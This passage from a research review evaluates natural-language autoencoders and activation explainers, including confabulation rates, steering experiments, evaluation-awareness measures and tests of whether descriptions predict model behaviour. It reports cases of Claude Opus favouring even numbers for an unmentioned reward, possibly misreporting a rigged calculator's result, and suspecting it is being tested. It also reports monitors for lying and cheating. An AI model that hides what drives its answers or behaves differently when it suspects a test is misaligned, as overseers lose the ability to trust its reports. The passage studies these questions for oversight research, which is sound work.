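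Two results count against the possibility that an independent reconstructor does badly because it is weaker or unused to the phrasing. The true claims stayed grounded, which general weakness would not explain. Dingeto also trained another reconstructor on descriptions with different phrasing and a different order of facts, and got nearly the same results. These findings are strong evidence that the codes belonged to the pairs that had trained together.

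It is much less clear that codes matter in NLAs for ordinary language models. The artificial stories have small, fixed vocabularies, and every description has to fill all five gaps, even when the activation contains nothing about some of them. Dingeto found a similar mismatch with Pythia-160M, a small open model. At a threshold of 0.02, 48% of the words that the NLA reported from the text were grounded, but only 6% were true. Those words also came from a template, and the result doesn't show that an outside reconstructor would fail to understand them.

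Denamganaï swapped the released NLAs' reconstructors between model families and found some sign of useful private conventions for Gemma but none for Qwen. The reconstructors also rebuilt activations almost as well from plain English written by an outside model as from descriptions by the models they were paired with. Private conventions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the false claims in the table of released NLAs.

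### The 2% figure

Dingeto applied the flip test to 1,517 specific claims that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B made about ordinary web text. The descriptions rebuilt the activations well, with an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends heavily on whether each edit changes only the intended claim. Dingeto first tried a language model that often rewrote more than that, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. The reported figures use edits from a different model, 99.3% of which changed only the intended claim.

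Dingeto warns that 2% is a lower bound because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a related check on a topic that the activation was known to encode, the reconstruction method recovered it only 28% of the time. Redundancy also lowers the figure, because flipping a claim has little effect on the reconstruction if the rest of the description implies that claim.

The result can also depend on which false word replaces the true one. In a test on a version of Pythia-160M, a random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the least damaging one lowered it by only 0.022. With a threshold of 0.05, the same claim could therefore count as grounded or ungrounded.

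The figure still gives some evidence about what the reconstruction uses. Probes recovered specific facts from Qwen's activations about a third as well as they recovered the general subject, so many of the details may have been missing from the activation. If so, the NLA has no detail to read and makes one up because it tends to write specific sentences. In one set-up with the artificial stories, by contrast, probes recovered certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the NLA reported them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

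The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that the details hardly matter. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations produced by its NLA for Qwen3.6-27B had no support in the input. Across 400 descriptions, replacing all the specifics with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while changing the topics and style but keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.072. The difference was larger on Anthropic's released NLAs, at 0.394 against 0.103.

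Both results can be right, because a description can depend heavily on its names as a group but hardly at all on any single name. Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the post's author changed all the specifics together, so no unchanged name could make up for a changed one.

The post concludes that the false details carry most of the information, but its experiment doesn't establish this. The replaced specifics included quotations, and an NLA can get a text's last token right inside an otherwise invented quotation, as in an example from Zhang and Turner. Reconstruction depends heavily on the part of a description about that token, so replacing the specifics could have hurt reconstruction mainly by removing a few correct fragments. Replacing the false and true specifics separately would show which matter more.

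### What each percentage counts

These studies report figures from 2% to over 90%, sometimes for the same target model, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Result | Out of | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| 64%, 28% and 24% (Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Claims about themes, entities and details that the text can settle | The text supports the claim |
| 76% to 93% (four open models, Lek and colleagues) | All claims about the text so far | The text contradicts the claim or doesn't support it |
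| 55% to 75% (the same four models) | Tokens in the description | The token belongs to such a claim |
| 7.6% (Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and Turner) | Claims that the judge could assess | Average truth score, with partial credit |
| About 2% (Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto) | Specific claims that a language model picked out as salient | Flipping the claim lowers the reconstruction score by more than 0.05 |

Lek and colleagues' figure implies that 7.4% of the released Qwen NLA's claims were supported. This is close to Zhang and Turner's 7.6%, but largely by luck, because the two figures come from different NLAs, texts and judges, and only Zhang and Turner's judge gave partial credit. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLA for the same Qwen model, 16.3% of its claims were supported.

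Grounded claims are not a subset of true ones, so it also doesn't make sense to compare the 2% with these figures as if they were. In the story about Mia, one claim in five was true and three in five were grounded, but none was both.

Unsupported claims include true ones as well as false ones. If a description says that the writer is probably a student and the text neither says nor implies it, the claim is unsupported even if the writer is a student. A claim that contradicts the text can even be an accurate report of the target model's interpretation, if the model has misread the text.

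The percentages all exclude the claims that matter most to an auditor, such as "the model suspects a test", so those claims have no measured error rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they analyzed only claims about the input text. Lek and colleagues told their judge to ignore predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.

The error rate for claims about text is a poor substitute for the error rate for claims about a model's suspicions, because it could be too high or too low. Many false details about the text may be guesses at facts that had already faded from the activation, whereas a strong suspicion that affects the model's next words should still be there. On the other hand, a reader can check claims about the text against the text and discard the false ones, but a false claim about a suspicion looks just like a true one. The verbalizer also first learned to write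 claims about suspicions by imitating another model's guesses.

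## Do causal interventions on the target model bear the descriptions out?

Researchers can test a claim about what an internal state does by changing that state and checking whether the result matches the claim's prediction. This works even for claims that nobody can check by reading the model's input, such as that the model suspects it is being tested or is planning a rhyme.

The Dallas experiment, which Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark, shows what is needed to meet this standard. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output, suggested that Claude Haiku 3.5 got from Dallas to "Austin" by way of Texas. This remained a hypothesis until researchers swapped in the feature for California and the model answered "Sacramento". They had not inserted "Sacramento" itself, so the later layers apparently found the new state's capital, as the explanation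 predicted. Amnesic probing, which erases information and measures the damage, doesn't test such a specific prediction.

Šekrst and Geld point out that even this test has a weakness. The features belong to a second network trained to imitate Haiku, so they may not correspond exactly to anything in Haiku. But the researchers read the answer from Haiku itself, and if the imitation were misleading, it would tend to predict changes that don't appear there.

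### Steering with an edited description

An NLA allows a version of this test in which the researcher edits English instead of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation h.
2. A researcher edits the description, for instance by changing "rabbit" to "mouse".
3. The reconstructor R turns both versions into vectors, and the researcher takes the difference.
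4. The researcher adds the difference to h at a chosen strength α and lets the target continue.

In symbols,

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The researchers first tried this on a couplet. Given a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered only at the line break.

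At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been imperfectly reconstructed.

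They also tried replacing h with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The Haiku result is better evidence that the activation at the line break controls the rhyme, because the new vector replaced h instead of being added to it at whatever strength worked.

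But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer this objection with a second experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but when it was present Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

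The NLA's descriptions at the end of the formula said that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", averaged the difference over five descriptions and added the result at that one token. Over ten repetitions with fresh descriptions, this raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it can't have worked by promoting odd answers directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief the model used when choosing its answer.

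The random vector is a weak control. Opus gives an odd number when it has no reward formula, so anything that obscured the formula could have had the same effect as turning the reward into a penalty. The random vector shows that arbitrary interference isn't enough, but an edit that changed "reward" to some irrelevant word would be a better comparison. The behaviour also changed dramatically with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

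Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice but question whether that state was a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may have responded as it would to a new line in its prompt saying that even numbers lose points. The steering would have the same effect if the state were a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

### Could the vector work if the description were false?

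The formula for Δ uses the original description only as text to subtract. If Opus had planned nothing at the line break, and the verbalizer had guessed "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and "grab it", the edit would still produce a vector for replacing a rabbit with a mouse. Adding that vector could still make the line end with "mouse". Used this way, the reconstructor turns text into steering vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer, a method built for that purpose, as its closest precedent.

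A control without the verbalizer would settle whether successful steering is evidence for the verbalizer's description. A researcher would write a description by hand, make the same edit, pass both versions through the reconstructor and steer with the difference between the outputs. If this worked equally well, successful steering would be no evidence for the verbalizer's description, although the description might still be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report such a control.

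*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) extended the method to a model's reasoning but didn't run the control either. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and used it to describe the model's activations at paragraph breaks. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed passage predicting either that the calculation would continue or that the model would say "Wait, let me double-check that." The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with an expression of doubt after a single edit at low strength.

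| Added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph (%) | Before a "Wait" paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Vector from the "doubt" edit | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Vector from the "continue" edit | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5 | 94.1 |

Comparing two opposite edits is a better control than using a random vector alone, because both vectors come from the same reconstructor and from similar text. The results show that the meaning of the edit influences the model. Repeatedly adding an averaged "continue" vector also shortened the model's answers to a standard set of school maths problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

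None of this shows that the original descriptions were true, and some of Vitenko's other results suggest that they contributed little. Averaged vectors built from different pieces of reasoning had cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. Rewording the inserted passage changed the direction more, with an average similarity of 0.754 between five paraphrases. The vector therefore seems to depend more on what Vitenko wrote than on which activations the verbalizer described. However, most of those activations came from just before a doubt, so their descriptions were probably alike.

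One of the descriptions used in a near-identical rebuild of the main vector contains a quoted sentence that isn't in the model's reasoning. The quotation appears in both the original and edited versions of the description, so much of its effect probably cancels out. An intervention can therefore work even when a description contains something invented.

The text of an edit doesn't always predict its effect, either. When Vitenko averaged the "doubt" vectors from 35 places and added the result throughout the model's reasoning, the number of doubts didn't clearly change. Reversing the "continue" vector did add doubts. One possible reason is that the 35 places all came just before a doubt, so the activations there may already have held most of what the edit would add. Vitenko says the study doesn't show whether the verbalizer is needed, and puts the missing control first on a list of future work.

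The strength of the steering is another problem. The formula rescales Δ, so the size of the change doesn't depend on how far apart the two descriptions are. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the two rebuilt vectors differ by 0.2. At α = 0.5, the formula adds a vector two and a half times as long as that difference. This may be why steering worked on Opus but replacing the activation did not.

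*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured how much size can matter for another kind of steering vector. One vector made Qwen turn verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate English into Spanish. They were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the task. When shortened to the length of that difference, they did almost nothing, as did transplanting the model's own activation at the same layer from a successful run. A vector can therefore produce the right answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. The researchers tested one task in each model, chosen because steering worked well, so it isn't clear how common this is.

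They also give an example of an edit that does change a state. They trained a model to track a position through a series of moves, then changed one part of the position inside the model without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The reward experiment could use a similar test: if Opus really takes even numbers to be penalized, the same vector should change its answer to a different question, such as which numbers lose points.

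### The calculator that returned 492

Some descriptions have support from methods that don't use the reconstructor. In the rigged calculator case, the system prompt said that users couldn't see the tool's output but that Opus 4.6 should report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up the NLA's account with an attribution graph, in which features for "ends in 91", from Opus's own answer, contributed more to the reply than a feature for "ends in 92", from the tool's answer.

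Still, the graph only estimates causes from how sensitive the output is to small changes. The missing test, comparable to inserting California in the Dallas example, is to suppress the "91" features and see whether Opus reports 492. The graph also provides no evidence about the descriptions' references to deception at the point where Opus gave its answer. Because these references didn't appear earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take them to mean that Opus had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

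The model that answered an English message in Russian still did so when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message. This fits the NLA's early mentions of Russian.

### Evaluation awareness

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check, because nobody knows when it is present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed too. For each conversation, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the conversation as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model agreed 97% of the time with two of the researchers, who graded 186 descriptions by hand.

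| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations or real use | NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; on 7 of the 10, Opus never voiced a suspicion |
| Adding or subtracting a vector for "this is a test" | Awareness rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting the user's prompts to be more realistic | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

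For a noise floor, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude Code, a programming tool. The measure flagged two of them (4%), and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a score just above 5% means little. Counting any mention in 50 descriptions also magnifies small errors. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the measure would flag

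1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of conversations.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Random sampling explains some of the gap, because the statement is a small part of a long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

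Šekrst and Geld go further, objecting that a state that encoded artificial-looking prompts or the format of a benchmark would also differ between evaluations and real use, and would also weaken when someone made the prompts more realistic. The three manipulations show that the descriptions follow *some* difference between the conditions, but not that this difference is a belief about being tested.

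Some of the descriptions that counted as aware fit this alternative well. One contains "Consistent with swebench task format", and another mentions a "GPQA-style question"; both name well-known benchmarks. A model can recognize the style of a benchmark question without concluding that it is being tested. Probes for evaluation awareness have a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports evidence from Llama 3.1 8B that such probes may respond to a benchmark's layout rather than to the model's situation.

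This objection applies less to the steering results, because the researchers built the vector by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. But if adding the vector makes the descriptions mention a test, that mainly shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when someone inserts it. Subtracting the vector is more informative. On three evaluations, stronger subtraction steadily reduced mentions of a test by both the NLA and the model itself.

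The wording of the prompts used to build such a vector matters, though. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two directions built from different wordings of "evaluation" were much less alike than two built from the same wording with different examples. Repeating the steering with several wordings would show whether the result depends on one of them.

A more precise experiment would separate whether a prompt looks like a test from whether it is one. It could use exam questions pasted in by real users and evaluations written to look like ordinary requests. If the NLA reported a test for the pasted questions but not for the disguised evaluations, it would be tracking format. However, the target model can be wrong about its situation, so even this result wouldn't show with certainty what the model believed.

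### Training explainers on the results of interventions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers on the measured results of interventions, whereas most explainers learn from facts about text. In one task, the target model processes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the sentence, the inserted activation and its location, and must predict whether the target's answer will change and what it will be. In another task, the explainer predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed.

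The answer key records what the target did, whereas the key in earlier training data might describe a state the target never had. Anyone who doubts an answer can check it by running the intervention. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole answer right.

| Target | Explainer | Replacing activations (%) | Removing a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
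| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li, Guo and colleagues call this privileged access, but most of it doesn't seem to come from reading activations. When they trained Qwen on the first task without the inserted activation, it still scored 59.9%, only 4.1 points less than with the activation and more than Llama scored with it. On the hint task, the explainer gets no activation. A copy of the target can do well on both tasks by processing the sentence much as the target would. That ability is useful for prediction, but it is different from being able to describe an activation it is shown.

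A third task, describing the kinds of input that a vector responds to, depends more on reading the vector because the explainer isn't given a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own ordinary activations, while Qwen scored 21.1 on the same activations. But the older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar, scored 49.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 12.6, which rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained an adapter to align its activations with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Explainers apparently do better when their activations are similar to the target's, even if they are different models.

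Bazzani and Mossing used an intervention to test NLAs in a similar way. They gave Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had influenced Qwen. None of their changes to the NLA clearly improved its results on this test. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

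### What would count as refutation

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer. In the experiments, adding a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though they seldom mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether information about which option the expert had named affected the computation behind the explanation.

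The standard compares each intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks the specific information in question:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

In the strongest case, a direction that identified the expert's choice very accurately had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction, which would usually count as a positive result. But when Eftekharizadeh built another direction the same way from scrambled labels, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. This test applies Hewitt and Liang's control task to an intervention, and it shows why having a larger effect than a random vector isn't enough. The standard also requires researchers to check how much each edit changes the model's state, since two vectors of equal length can change it by different amounts.

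The same approach gives each of the NLA claims a result that would count against its evidence:

| Claim in the description | Evidence so far | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus plans to rhyme with "rabbit" | Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme | The same edit to a hand-written text works as well |
| Opus believes that even numbers earn a reward | Changing "reward" to "penalty" produces more odd numbers | An irrelevant edit of the same size works as well |
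| Opus relied on its own answer, 491 | An attribution graph agrees | Opus still reports 491 after researchers suppress the "91" features |
| Opus suspects a test | Descriptions change under three manipulations | Exam-style questions from real users produce the same descriptions |

Such results would remove the support for a claim without proving it false. Eftekharizadeh says a failed control shows only that a claim is "not established", because the model may use the information by a route the experiment didn't touch. Refuting the claim requires an intervention known to work when the described state is present. The failure to change Opus's rhyme by replacing its activation doesn't meet that requirement. The same method worked on Haiku, but there the NLA was at a layer already known to matter, and nobody has identified the corresponding layer in Opus.

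## Do the descriptions help anyone predict what the model will do?

In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on changed inputs, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. For example, an observer told that a model gave a wrong answer because of a hint in its prompt would predict that removing the hint changes the answer.

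Researchers can check a prediction about how a model will respond to a changed input by running that input, without knowing what any activation encodes. They can also measure how much an explainer improves predictions by giving one reader the transcript and a description of the activations, and another reader only the transcript. An explainer that merely recovers the text should give the first reader no advantage, because both readers already have the text.

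### Finding behaviour to explain

Earlier tests of this kind mostly relied on hints that researchers had planted in prompts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that arose by itself. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
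2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting that behaviour in a single answer.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops the weakest investigations.

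One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. A function in the script multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the parameter "max", rounds down and adds the parameter "min". With max = 10 and min = 2, the results run from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced each step correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
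| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3 |
| Rename only "max" | 17 |
| Rename only "min" | 7 |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57 |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93 |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43 |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest the limits of a range and override the arithmetic. The evidence is good, since the error became rarer as the names suggested limits less strongly. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out bugs to stay helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

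Each test item states that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the test excludes anything in between. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" gives a true statement, and adding the comment gives a false one. The false statements aren't obviously false, because the agent had thought each edit worth testing. Filters removed vague causes, effects that didn't recur and edits that changed several things at once, leaving 1,294 statements for Gemma.

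### Predicting with and without the tools

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a statement and gave the probability that the statement was true. In the baseline it saw nothing else. In the other conditions it could also use one tool up to five times: an activation oracle, which it could ask anything about any stretch of the transcript; an NLA; or an SAE with labelled features. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table shows AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

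| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no gain with Qwen3-8B as the target, whether or not it reasoned before answering. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, removed the filters, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced a gain, so one badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the result. They don't know the highest score a predictor could reach, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

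The tools changed the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus reversed its answer on 16% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, and more than four fifths of those reversals were to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true statements and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Opus mostly just became more likely to answer "no effect", which is consistent with the nearly unchanged AUC.

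The descriptions helped Opus in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations. Opus first attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. But the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned optimization and never decompilers, which suggested a memorized association, and Opus correctly changed its prediction. In another case, Gemma had filled in a Twitch channel name the user never gave, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA described famous streamers. This was plausible because the channel belongs to one, but it pointed to the wrong cause, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

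The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. A language model judge found an explicit statement of the cause for 3 of 479 true statements. It found weaker clues for 47% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones, so the descriptions did contain some useful information. But adding those clues to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001.

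The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. With the random-number function, "max", "min" and the range are all in the prompt, and a description that mentions all of them doesn't show which one matters.

### Useful descriptions and faithful ones

An accurate description can still fail this test. For example, "The code defines a range using max and min" might be true and grounded, but someone who has read the transcript already knows it. CHIVE's result is therefore evidence that the tools aren't useful for this task, but not that they were confabulating.

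A description can also be useful without coming from the target's state. For example, an explainer that recovered the code could warn from general knowledge that such names are easy to misread, which would help a weaker reader.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the predictor. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE investigations to train two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. The models' explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

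Some researchers value NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, which an auditor then checks by other means. Karvonen and colleagues questioned whether auditors need an NLA for that. They described four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including the unexpected Russian reply and the rigged calculator, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at each cause. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Karvonen's team knew the answers when writing the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result suggests that thinking of a possible cause is often easier than choosing between causes, where CHIVE found no benefit.

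### Did the hint cause the answer?

Bazzani and Mossing asked a similar question about a single activation in their hint test, in which a black square marks a wrong option. In an earlier version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA had to reveal whether the squares marked the right answers to a series of questions, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing instead asked about the square's effect on Qwen3-8B. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer both times. The test has 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

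The judge read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled descriptions from other cases, so it could pick up indirect signs of influence even if no description mentioned influence outright. But the scores stayed flat after the first 100 of 500 training updates. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations hold little of this information, and they cite CHIVE in support.

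Or they may have looked in the wrong place, since the square comes before Qwen has chosen an answer. Denamganaï found that position matters in a similar test, in the study that compared true accounts of conversations with false copies. The study treats an NLA as the speaker in a signalling game, where the speaker sees an activation and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick the true account from several candidates. In training, though, the NLA's only listener is the reconstructor, which never chooses between rival accounts.

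In the hint test, Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after seeing a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. The hint changed Qwen's answer in half the cases, and in the rest it recommended the answer Qwen also gave without it. Both kinds of transcript show a hint followed by the letter it recommends, so a reader can distinguish them only by checking what Qwen answers without the hint. The listener had to choose whether Qwen's answer came from the hint or from its own knowledge.

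Every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, so a listener who knows the subject could score 0.82 on the MMLU questions without any information about Qwen, by attributing every wrong answer to the hint. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases with a wrong hint separately. In those cases, the NLA's descriptions didn't help a language model judge at all, while the transcript closed 17% of the gap between the control score and a perfect one. The judge may have used the transcript to estimate how tempting the hint was.

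Qwen's activations just before the answer did contain relevant information, since a linear probe on them distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.73 on MMLU and 0.72 on a second set of questions. For Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 0.87 and 0.76. Denamganaï chose this position because the probe did best there out of nine positions, so Qwen's scores are probably a little too high. At the end of the hint itself, the probe was close to chance, which supports the idea that Bazzani and Mossing read the activation too early. The Qwen NLA's descriptions of that earlier position mentioned the content of hints, but none of its 465 descriptions from just before the answer mentioned a hint.

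Denamganaï also replaced Gemma's NLA with an activation oracle and with the logit lens. For the accounts of conversations, the table shows how much of the gap between the control score and a perfect score each one closed for the language model judge.

| Source of the text | Telling conversations apart (%) | Telling true accounts from false copies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 77 | 26 |
| Activation oracle, same layer as the NLA | 60 | 19 |
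| Activation oracle, its usual layer | 47 | 8 |
| Logit lens | 21 | 7 |

On the hint test, the judge did slightly worse with the oracle's text than with text about an unrelated case. The comparison put the oracle at a disadvantage. It was trained to answer specific questions, but it received only the request "Describe this text" and wasn't given the rival accounts. It also hadn't been trained on the NLA's layer. In CHIVE, however, the predictor could ask an oracle any question, and the oracle still didn't help.

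### Where the information goes missing

The activations may lack the information needed to predict what the model will do. An activation comes from one run of the model. Gemma's may strongly represent a range from "min" to "max" without representing what Gemma would write if the names were "a" and "b". What Gemma would write depends on its weights, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tool may need access to them. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, even though only the model itself could draw on its own internal computation.

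Denamganaï's probe is the best evidence that explainers leave out information present in the activations. The probe was trained on labelled examples of what to detect, whereas nothing in an NLA's training rewards it for reporting that a hint changed an answer. But this evidence covers only one kind of cause. CHIVE has no comparable probe, so its results can't show whether the tools missed information or the activations didn't contain it.

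Readers can also misuse a description. Gemini's AUC fell by 0.139 with the NLA, while Opus's fell by only 0.006. But misuse is a less convincing explanation for the lack of any gain. Opus did no better on short transcripts when it received the NLA's description of every token, and the weak clues added almost nothing even when the researchers statistically combined them with Opus's predictions.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a new role, the observer. The observer can draw on everything the model computed during the conversation, so the design doesn't need to pass selected activations to a separate explainer. Some of the training data comes from a version of CHIVE. The table shows the average AUC on five tests of whether the model had, for example, lied, cheated on a coding task or given in to a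 user's opinion.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |

The activation oracle again did worse than a reader of the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes this as evidence that access to the model's own internals helps. But both also scored far below the outside model, which had no such training, so they may just have been poor monitors. Unlike CHIVE's tests, most of these are about what the model did rather than how an edit would change it. The paper leaves open whether the observer reads the model's internal state or has learned to predict its behaviour as an outsider would.

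## Can explainers be trained to invent less or to signal doubt?

An explainer can become more accurate without getting better at reading activations. Suppose most of the Scandinavian novelists in its training data are Swedish. A reward for true answers will teach it to say "Sweden" whenever the activation is unclear, and it will be right more often. The same reward will penalize it for correctly reporting that the target mistakenly associates Halvorsen with Denmark. A remedy for confabulation therefore has to make the explainer's claims depend more on the activation, as well as making more of them true.

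### Better questions and more activations

Bauer and colleagues blame some of the oracles' inventions on the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not hold in a readable form, so an oracle trained to answer them may learn to guess. They replaced these questions with their own questions about reasoning the target had not yet produced, and made three other changes to the oracle for Qwen3-8B. To measure the effects, they built AObench, a suite of 11 tasks that includes finding secret words, detecting sycophancy and predicting the answer the target would give if interrupted. They adjusted the scores so that chance performance is 0.

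| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
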